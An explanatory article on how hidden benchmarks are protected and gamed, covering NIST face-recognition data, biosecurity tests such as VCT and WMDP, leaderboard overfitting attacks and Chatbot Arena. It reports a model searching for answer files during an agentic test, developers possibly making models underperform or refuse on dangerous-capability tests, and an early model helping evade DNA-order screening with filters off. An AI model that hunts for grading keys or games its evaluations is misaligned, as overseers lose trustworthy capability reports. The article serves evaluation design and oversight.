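Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont objected in the magazine Slate in 2019 that the people in NIST's photographs had never agreed to take part. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that they relied on public documents and on records they obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The people pictured included exploited children, visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere, and people who had died.

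NIST holds that the usual research rules do not apply. Its Research Protections Office decided that the 2021 study, which simulated airport boarding, was "not human subjects research" under federal regulations. Grother and colleagues also point out that agencies collected the images in the 2019 study for authorised travel, immigration or law enforcement purposes. These replies address whether NIST may use the photographs, but they do not show that anyone consented. Visa applicants can hardly refuse to provide a photograph, and providing one does not mean agreeing to help companies test their products.

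Withholding the images reduces the harm, since no developer gets a copy. Asking for consent would also have drawbacks. Volunteer studies have been too small to measure rare errors in many groups, and the groups with the highest false match rates benefit when those errors are exposed. This argument for using images without consent is weaker for tests that mainly help companies rank their products.

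*CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) describes the hardest case, a DHS-sponsored test that used only images of exploited children. The children could not give meaningful consent, and further use of the images may wrong them. But software that works on these images could help investigators identify victims, and nobody could lawfully publish the images as an open benchmark.

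### Checking the labels and tuning to the scores

Outsiders cannot inspect the photographs, so they cannot tell how many have the wrong name attached. This matters more as the software improves. In the 2021 study, the best algorithm failed to match 0.13% of travellers who had one earlier photograph on file. If the records attached the wrong photograph to one traveller in a thousand, most of those failures would come from errors in the data. NIST could look for such errors as the Spam Track's organisers did, but nobody outside NIST could verify the work.

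Instead of releasing the images from its 2019 study, NIST published descriptions and examples of each dataset and more than 1,200 pages of charts. Independent research also supports the general pattern in the study's main finding. Researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology had found higher false match rates for African Americans than for white people in a different collection of mugshots. Their result cannot confirm the exact rate for each algorithm that NIST tested.

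The detailed results also make it possible to tune algorithms to the test images, which is called adaptive overfitting, and the FAQ lists slowing this as the first reason for limiting submissions. Even so, a developer can submit three times a year, or about thirty times in a decade. In January 2026 a new version of Entrust's face recognition algorithm placed 178th in a comparison of visa and border photographs, up from 289th for the previous version, according to Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. The ranking does not show how much of that gain would carry over to other photographs. New images are a better safeguard than the waiting period between submissions, because an algorithm that merely fits the old images should do worse on new ones. NIST has added some over the years, including photographs from kiosks, which it added to one of the FATE tests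 in January 2025.

### From the test machine to the airport

A good result on withheld photographs may not carry over to a different camera or task. The privacy group EPIC objects that NIST does not regularly test with the blurred, badly lit or averted faces that police often search for. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or photographs from the internet. Grother and colleagues reply that they found large differences in false matches even in high-quality portraits, so poor photography cannot fully explain them. In 2024, NIST set up a separate test for faces in video.

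Police investigators also often set the threshold to zero, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, and a person chooses among them. The outcome then depends heavily on the reviewer, but NIST's tests don't include this human review.

The 2021 airport study came closer to field conditions. Grother, Hom and colleagues simulated 567 flights by comparing photographs of departing travellers with sets of 420 people, each represented by a picture from an earlier arrival. They also used sets of 42,000 people to represent a security checkpoint. The table shows the percentage of travellers that each of five algorithms failed to match, with one earlier photograph per person.

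| Algorithm | Submitted | Missed among 420 people | Missed among 42,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs-010 | February 2021 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| Idemia-008 | March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.49% |
| Microsoft-006 | October 2018 | 0.71% | 3.21% |
| NEC-003 | October 2018 | 1.29% | 1.78% |
| Idemia-004 | June 2018 | 8.13% | 17.81% |

NEC's algorithm was one of the two most accurate of 2018 on large mugshot searches. On border photographs, it did worse than Microsoft's at the simulated gate but better at the checkpoint. A buyer who relied on one ranking could therefore choose the wrong product, even though NIST had withheld the data properly and scored every algorithm the same way.

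The simulation also left out much of what happens at an airport. NIST did not know which camera had taken each photograph, or where and when, so it could not recreate real flights. Grother and colleagues could not be sure that the images represented those in the working system. They suggest that a border agency could run trials at the gate, or give a laboratory its actual images and the algorithm it uses. NIST and US Customs and Border Protection had planned a laboratory test of this kind, but it did not take place for several reasons, including the COVID pandemic.

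## Tests of dangerous biological knowledge

NIST withholds photographs to protect the people in them, but other organisers withhold test questions because readers could misuse the answers. Many laboratory methods in biology are dual-use, meaning they can serve medicine or help someone make a weapon. Testers have to ask about these methods to find out whether a model would help an attacker, but publishing the answers could also help an attacker.

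### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in 2025, measures how well a person or model can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment. According to Time, its makers came from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The test has 322 questions that combine text and images, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. Virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked them, aiming to test practical know-how that is hard to find through a web search.

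Each question has four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others, with no partial credit. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works. Requiring a fully correct selection also makes scores look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, with independent errors, would get only 22% of five-statement questions right. At 91% per statement, the score would be about 62%.

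Few virologists know every family of viruses, so the experts answered questions from their own specialities, averaging 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test. In the fairer comparison, on questions matched to each virologist's expertise, o3 beat 94% of them.

Scores have risen since then. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship model, both on the original test and on a revised version that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results for open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, on the 107 revised questions that need no images.

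| Who answered | Questions | Who ran the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, 2025 | Original, own specialities | VCT's makers | 22.1% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | VCT's makers | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Original | VCT's makers | 43.8% |
| Reflection AI's Beam | Revised, text only | Reflection AI | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Revised, text only | Reflection AI | 56.4% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Original and revised | SecureBio | About 61% |

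The last three scores are not strictly comparable because SecureBio left out questions that the model refused to answer, while Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers. But every model in the table did far better than the experts, who scored 21.1% on the revised text-only questions.

A high score does not show that a model would help a beginner do harm. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a science background five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. Both models score at least 50% on VCT's text-only questions. Yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero, and one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. The trial was too small to compare the two models, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, but the results suggest that a novice can fail at this kind of planning even with a knowledgeable model's help.

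### Who gets the questions

SecureBio shares some of its tests with developers and runs others for them. Reflection AI ran VCT itself, three times on each of 13 models, most of them made by other companies. Since it also graded the answers, it must have had the answer key.

The contracts forbid developers to train on any part of the tests. SecureBio also adds canary strings to the files and searches the web for leaked questions. When it runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary statistics, so the developer cannot tell which questions its model got wrong.

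Its main check is a further set of questions that is kept private. A model that has memorised the shared questions should do worse on these. But if the private set held only 50 questions, chance would typically move a score of 60% by about seven points either way, so a small leak would go unnoticed.

On most benchmarks, the worry is that a developer will inflate its score, but on a test of dangerous knowledge it may prefer a low score, which supports the case for releasing the model. Accidental contamination would raise the score and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that had the questions could lower the score by training the model to refuse them or to forget those particular answers, while leaving its wider knowledge in place. The reserved questions would also help reveal this, since the model should do better on them than on the shared ones.

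### Publishing a safer substitute

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made their test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), public. It cost over $200,000 to develop and originally had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They objected that governments and leading developers kept their own tests private, which prevented other researchers from working on ways to reduce the risk. Each private test also covered only a few routes to harm, so a low score gave little information about the others.

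They were particularly interested in unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers need a shared test to compare unlearning methods.

Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels so that they could publish their questions safely. The lowest is textbook science, which a model should keep. The highest is directly usable information about weapons, which they left out. The questions come from the middle level and cover topics that lead up to the most dangerous knowledge, resemble it or form a component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed sensitive material and anything subject to US export controls. They also left out some areas of biology because even listing them in public seemed unwise.

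The results are therefore indirect. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not mean a model is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the pieces. Making the questions safe to publish can also make the test less useful. Li and colleagues justified including some of the biology on the grounds that a low-skilled person could readily find it online, but a model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little to the danger. The answers to VCT's questions are hard to look up, so the test is a better measure of what a model adds, but publishing those answers would also reveal more.

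Even WMDP is only partly open. Researchers must fill in a form, CAIS and SecureBio's *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, to request the collection of biology papers used to test unlearning. Applicants must name their collaborators and agree not to share the papers with anyone else. The question set has also shrunk, to the 3,668 questions listed in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning.

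### What a reader of a system card can check

A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing of a new model. Many of the biology results in these cards come from tests that outsiders have never seen. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. None of them included a sample question from a chemical or biological benchmark, fully described how the testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or stated what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong.

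Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Readers could learn very little from the score because they could not tell whether the questions required facts or plans, or whether a good answer was a summary or a detailed procedure.

More recent cards have similar gaps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which asks a model to estimate whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. This is a small sample, and readers can't tell whether the outcomes were easy to guess.

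Access to the questions can change how a result is interpreted. OpenAI's card gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same VCT score, 59%, which suggested that the new model was no better at virology. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. There is no sign of bad faith, since OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader with only the card could not have discovered the gap between the two models.

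How much outsiders can check depends on who has the test.

| What a reader wants to know | Published test | Private test shared with several organisations | Developer's own secret test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the questions relevant and the answers correct? | Anyone with the expertise can check | The organisations with access can check | Only the developer and people it invites can check |
| Would another tester get the same score? | Anyone with access to the model can try | Another organisation with the test can try | Readers rely on the developer |
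| Did the model see the questions in training? | Hard to rule out, because they are online | The organiser can compare scores on reserved questions | Readers rely on the developer |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by testing it only with its safeguards on. A low score then reflects the model's refusals, and anyone who gets around the safeguards will have a more capable assistant than the model card suggests.

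### Sharing the test or keeping it back

The main argument for sharing the questions with developers is that they can run the test on every version of a model, months before release, and act on the results while changes are still easy to make. Outside evaluators start later. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information.

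Developers that cannot obtain a good test have to write their own or go without one. A company may employ few virologists, and a small test that no outsider has reviewed is a poor substitute for one that many specialists wrote and checked. Results from in-house tests are also hard to compare across companies. Because SecureBio shared VCT, Reflection AI could publish results for 13 models under the same conditions.

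However, a developer that has the questions and answers can tune its model to them, deliberately or not, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Each copy is also another place from which the questions could leak. Models may also look for the answers during a test. In another SecureBio test, where models work on a computer instead of just answering questions, Reflection AI found that Beam had searched for files that might contain the marking scheme or expected answers. Beam found none, but a developer that runs such a test has to keep the answers out of the model's reach.

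The assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is good evidence for keeping an independent tester. SecureBio asked the model for help evading the safety checks on orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas previous models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, but the finding mattered because an attacker might get past the filters. Repeating the test cannot show how well the fix works on other requests, so a new set of requests would be stronger evidence.

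An independent tester may still depend on funding from the companies it tests. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. It discloses the funding in each public report and never accepts payment that depends on the result.

SecureBio's mix of shared and reserved questions seems the best available compromise. Developers can use the shared questions for early warnings, while the reserved ones let an outsider check the result in the system card. This only works if the outsider gets enough time with the model and is free to publish what it finds.

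### Current advice on handling the material

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends three levels of disclosure in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The public level includes the general method, the main results, the study's limitations and one sample question with any hazardous details removed. Detailed methods and full descriptions of how an attack might unfold go only to trusted experts, government agencies and other developers. Private test sets belong to the most restricted level, which is limited to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them to make a decision.

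The forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability, since details of how a model failed a test are less useful to an attacker. If a model passes a danger threshold, developers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This precaution is sensible, but it leaves the public with the least evidence about the models that cause the most concern.

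McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society for STREAM, a list of 28 things that a system card should report about chemical and biological tests. They also ask for a sample question, with parts blacked out if necessary, and a note on whether it is typical. If a developer has to leave out anything else for security reasons, it should show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the card. Readers still couldn't check the result themselves, but they wouldn't have to rely on the developer alone. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can help confirm developers' safety claims "in appropriate contexts".

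An international group is trying to make results comparable without sharing secret questions. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes regular meetings of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Members may discuss only public information, not unpublished questions, data or results. They plan to produce a common reporting template that covers details such as a model's reasoning setting, which can change a score even when the model and questions stay the same. Such a template can reveal that two institutes tested a model under different conditions, but it cannot show that their secret tests measure the same ability. NTI calls for further comparative studies where the published evidence is insufficient to determine this.

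## What leaks through a leaderboard

Even summary statistics like those SecureBio gives developers reveal a little about the hidden answers, and a developer that receives enough of them can start to reconstruct the answers. Adaptive overfitting is usually less deliberate. A team tries many versions of a system, keeps whatever raises the score, and ends up with a system that suits the test better than the task. The size of the effect is the gap between the system's score on the test and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

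### Two submissions a week

The organisers of the image classification benchmark ImageNet gave entrants the test images but kept the labels. Entrants sent their systems' answers to a server and got back an error rate. The rules allowed no more than two submissions a week. In May 2015, the organisers announced that one group had got around this limit.

The group came from the Chinese search company Baidu. According to ImageNet (2015), it used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rule would have allowed about 48. More than 40 of those submissions came within five days in March. Baidu had announced an error rate of 4.58%, which Zbigatron's *The Baidu and ImageNet Controversy* notes was only slightly lower than Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.9%.

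The organisers described two ways extra submissions help. A team can submit many nearly identical systems and report the luckiest, and it can use the test scores to decide which methods to develop further. The gain from luck is easy to estimate. On ImageNet's 100,000 test images, chance moves an error rate of about 5% by roughly 0.07 percentage points either way. The best of 200 equally good systems would beat their average by about 0.19 points if their errors were independent, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. Nearly identical systems make mostly the same errors, so the real gain from luck was probably much smaller. How much Baidu gained by using test scores to guide development is unknown.

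The organisers told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams', and asked it not to submit any entries for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu later dismissed the team's lead scientist, saying that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. AIwire (2015) named the scientist as Ren Wu. Wu had signed the apology, but told AIwire that the team broke no rules and that the cheating allegation was "completely baseless".

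### Working out the answers from the scores

Someone who sets out to exploit the scores can gain far more than this. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without looking at a single question. Suppose the test has *n* hidden yes/no answers and the server returns the share that each submission got right. In a slightly stronger version of their attack, the attacker takes four steps:

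1. Fill in *k* answer sheets by tossing a coin for every answer.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Reverse every answer on any sheet that scored below half, so that it now scores above half.
4. Make a final sheet that gives, for each question, the answer most of the *k* sheets now give.

With *n* = 4,000 questions and 400 sheets, a random sheet scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*), or 0.79 points. The average distance from 50%, above or below, is √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.63 points, so after step 3 the sheets score 50.63% on average. Because every answer was chosen by the same kind of coin toss, each sheet also has a 50.63% chance of being right on any particular question.

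That is almost worthless for one sheet, but the vote adds up 400 of them. On each question, an average of 202.5 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The final answer is right if more than 200 are, and since the average is a quarter of a standard deviation above 200, this happens about 60% of the time. In general, the average number of correct votes is √(2*k*/π*n*) standard deviations above half. Multiplying by the height of the normal curve at its centre, 1/√(2π), gives

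accuracy on the hidden answers ≈ 1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*)

as long as *k* is well below *n*. The attacker's true ability is still 50%, as any new set of questions would show.

Combining the sheets works much better than picking the best one, which would score about 52.3%. Blum and Hardt's own version discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, which halves the number of votes and gives a final score of about 57%. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, with 4,000 counting towards the leaderboard. The leaderboard score rose steadily with the number of submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Rounding the scores to five decimal places, as the competition platform Kaggle did, made no difference. With 4,000 labels, the organiser would have to round to roughly the nearest 1.6 points to interfere with the attack.

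Some scoring rules reveal answers faster. Many contests ask for probabilities and use the logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. An attacker can give each question a different probability, chosen so that every combination of right answers produces a different score. A single score then reveals several answers. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) reports a perfect score obtained this way in a cervical cancer screening contest, which was enough for fourth place out of 848 on the first-stage leaderboard. Kaggle treated that stage mainly as practice, so the attack did not decide who won.

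### Making each score reveal less

The simplest defence is to limit submissions. The table shows what the coin-tossing attack achieves on tests of two sizes.

| Submissions | 4,000 hidden answers | 100,000 hidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (about a year at two a week) | 55% | 51% |
| 400 | 60% | 52% |
| 1,600 | 69% | 54% |

A submission limit works best on a large test, and it works only if the organiser can tell who is submitting. Baidu's team got around ImageNet's limit by opening more accounts. NIST's face recognition tests are harder to abuse because developers cannot enter anonymously.

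Kaggle adds a second test set that it scores only once. Entrants answer all the questions without knowing which set each one belongs to. The public leaderboard uses the first set during the contest. When the contest closes, Kaggle uses the second set to rank the entries and decide the winners, so overfitting the first set doesn't help an entrant in the final ranking. However, the public leaderboard can still mislead everyone during the contest, and the second set is no longer fresh once Kaggle has released the final scores. A benchmark that has to last for years would need a new second set after each release of final scores.

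Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder to keep a public leaderboard accurate. The organiser chooses a margin, say one point, and the leaderboard compares each new entry with the team's previous best. If the entry beats that by more than the margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A team at 62% whose next entry scores 62.6% still sees 62%, and it would see the same if the entry had scored 40%. An entry at 63.4% moves the team up to 63%.

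With a one-point margin, a team's displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many entries it sends. This limits how much the team can learn from the feedback, and so how many different entries the feedback could lead it to make. If the test is large enough, all those possible entries will score close to their true values. Blum and Hardt prove that for *k* entries and a test of *n* examples, the leaderboard's error stays below a quantity proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow as fast as √(*k*/*n*). They also prove that no rule can do better than √(log(*k*)/*n*) in the worst case, even if entrants choose all their submissions in advance.

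The margin is hard to choose beforehand, so Blum and Hardt give a version that sets it from the data, based on whether an improvement is bigger than chance would usually produce. Against random sheets on 4,000 questions, the margin comes to about 1.1 points. The first sheet scores around 50%, about one in twelve of the others would beat it by the margin, and hardly any would then beat the new best. The attacker therefore learns of two or three useful sheets out of 400. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions, and the Ladder swapped only a few places in the top ten. Because that contest had little overfitting, the rerun shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it helps against a dishonest one comes from the attack with random sheets.

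This protection gives entrants less feedback, so they cannot tell a narrow miss from a large one. The Ladder also depends on knowing who is submitting. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds, so Baidu's 30 accounts would have required about 30 times as many. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improves the original guarantee by adding randomness. Halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data with the original Ladder and somewhat less than six times as much with the randomized version.

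Researchers often want feedback on every idea, including the ones that failed. To provide it, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose a reusable holdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The researcher can do anything with the training data but can reach the hidden data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the accuracies are close, the program confirms only that they agree, which reveals a single bit. If they are far apart, the model has overfitted, and the program returns the hidden-data accuracy with random noise added.

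The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. It ensures that changing one record would barely alter the answers, which also makes them hard to overfit. The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of overfitted ideas it has to correct grows no faster than the square of that size. A researcher who rarely overfits can therefore reuse the same hidden data for a very long time, but repeated overfitting eventually uses it up.

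### Why Kaggle's rankings held up

Such an attack is possible, but Kaggle's records show what usually happens in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Entrants got no feedback on the test data behind the final score until the contest ended, so a public score well above the final score would suggest adaptive overfitting.

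Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting to the public test sets. In most of the 34 contests scored by simple accuracy, the average gap between public and final scores was within two points, and the public score was higher about as often as the final one. Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had a test set that was very small or badly divided. One used a public set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

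They also looked separately at the top tenth of entries, which had the most opportunity to overfit. In a contest run by the insurer Allstate, public scores in this group were about one point too high. The contest received 24,532 submissions on a public set of 59,657 examples. Had its questions been yes/no, one attacker making that many submissions could have reached about 70% using random guesses. In many contests, a more sensitive statistical test found more large gaps than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change the broad conclusions about which entries were best.

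Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation for this, which is that ordinary researchers behave like the Ladder without meaning to. If they check only whether a new entry clearly beats their previous best and ignore small ups and downs, they take little information from the scores. Roelofs and colleagues cite theoretical work on two other explanations. Competing models tend to resemble one another, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer than a thousand independent tries. Tests with many possible answers per question are also harder to overfit than yes/no tests, because a wrong guess leaves many possibilities open.

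Four of the researchers behind the Kaggle study had earlier found the same pattern when they built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Although the old tests had been heavily used for years, progress on them carried over to the new ones.

Roelofs and colleagues go further and question whether limits on reusing a test make results more reliable at all. Their data cannot settle that, because Kaggle restricted how often teams could submit and based its prizes on the second set, so contestants had little reason to attack the public leaderboard. The study is good evidence that a large hidden test remains reliable in normal use under Kaggle's rules, which were later used in contests for the reasoning test ARC-AGI. It is much weaker evidence about leaderboards where contestants compete for the public score itself.

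### Chatbot Arena

Since 2023, visitors to Chatbot Arena have typed in a request, read replies from two unnamed models and voted for the one they prefer, so there are no hidden answers to steal. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site, and its operators later renamed it LMArena and then Arena.

The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank chess players. Each model *i* has a strength *p*ᵢ, and the chance that it beats model *j* is *p*ᵢ/(*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The operators find the strengths that best fit the votes and convert them to a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Because users keep asking new questions, memorising old ones should help less than it would on a fixed test.

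In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers could still gain an unfair advantage by choosing which results to publish and by collecting users' requests. They studied about two million votes on 243 models. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of their own models was appearing less often than expected.

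Developers could enter unreleased model variants under false names, see their scores and withdraw them. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta, all entered shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rises to 43 with its entries on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories.

### The best of 27

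If Meta's 27 variants had been equally good, their scores would still have differed because different people voted on them. A normally distributed score has a 97.7% chance of falling below two standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 27 scores do so is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so the best score has about a 46% chance of exceeding that level. The expected value of the best score is almost exactly two standard deviations above the average.

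The gain in points depends on the number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the operators they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of around 11. At that precision, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 22 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the average gain lower, at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes. By the same arithmetic, the best of 27 would gain about 10.

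A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes, a difference no user would notice. But scores on the leaderboard are so close that four other models ranked between Cohere's two identical copies of the same model.

LMArena replies that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer allowed to discard the lower score can benefit from that noise. LMArena has a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues say in one place that it shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another that it shows about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers chose themselves.

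Real variants differ in quality as well as luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Luck may explain some of the gap, but if voters prefer one version, new votes will not remove its advantage. LMArena considers testing variants a service because it helps developers find their best models. It would be one if developers then released the version they chose and voters wanted the same things as other users.

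With Llama 4, the first condition failed, although nobody had stolen any answers. Meta's original score came from a version that the public could not download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators called it "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The Decoder reported that the downloadable version did significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard.

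### What developers learn from users' requests

Each vote also sends a user's request to two models, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every request the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the requests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from one of those two companies took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Entering private variants also brings in more requests. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

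The requests are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Even without repeats, a developer can learn from them what these voters like to ask about, including puzzles and programming, which are overrepresented.

To see how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained the same Cohere model three times, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from the site. An OpenAI model judged their answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the three versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

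| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain on ArenaHard is large, even though the researchers did not try to find the best mixture. They take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the improvement is specific to the Arena. That is only partly convincing, because practice at answering people's requests could make a model more helpful without teaching it facts. A different collection of real conversations would have been a better comparison. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment does not show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. It also does not show that Google or OpenAI trained on the requests they received.

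LMArena also disputes the shares and says open models accounted for 40.9% of the total. Most of the disagreement is about definitions, because LMArena was responding to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, which excludes open-weight models. Singh and colleagues' estimates for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

### The operators' reply and the new rules

Singh and colleagues call the private testing an undisclosed policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replies that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. The rule on testing unreleased models anonymously was public by April 2024, when Willison (2024) quoted it, but the quoted passage did not mention entering many variants at once. LMArena promised in its reply to state this explicitly in future. Smaller developers could easily have missed that larger ones were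 entering many variants.

The rules changed several times afterwards. On 27 May 2025, LMArena announced that it would label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes if its developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. It also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had counted 205 that had quietly stopped appearing. That July, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena began giving less weight to the models that appear most often. In September, it extended the label, now called "preliminary", to every model tested anonymously before release.

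New votes remove the effect of luck only gradually if the old votes still count. If a model gained 10 points by selection over 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes would leave a gain of about 6. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the whole gain.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, deals with the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score before the full release must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can be tested again. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

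Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to take two stronger measures, which were to set a fixed limit on private variants, such as three at a time, and to publish every variant's score permanently. Arena has adopted neither. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle and withdraw any of them, and Arena still gives them conversations from those tests to help them improve their models. Publishing all the scores would be the more useful reform, because readers could discount a result they knew was the best of 27, and developers could still test as much as they liked.

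In June 2026, the site added a leaderboard for AI agents that relies less on votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* says it measures behaviour such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These scores are harder to raise with a charming style, but a developer that sees enough of them can still tune its models to them. The operators have already had to revise two of the measures. One gave no credit to models that needed no correction, and the other ignored sessions in which nothing went wrong.

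## Canary strings and encrypted answer files

Submission limits protect answers that an organiser has withheld. Many organisers instead publish the answers with the questions, and mainly worry that the files will end up in a developer's training data. BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game), a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, was released in 2022. Its makers marked the files with a canary string and relied on developers to filter out any file that contained it. The string later appeared in the output of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

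### How the string works

The BIG-bench string consists of a warning that benchmark data should never appear in training data, followed by a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) likens it to EICAR and GTUBE, harmless text that antivirus programs and spam filters are supposed to catch. The string belongs in every task file. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the makers also wanted it in any discussion of the benchmark.

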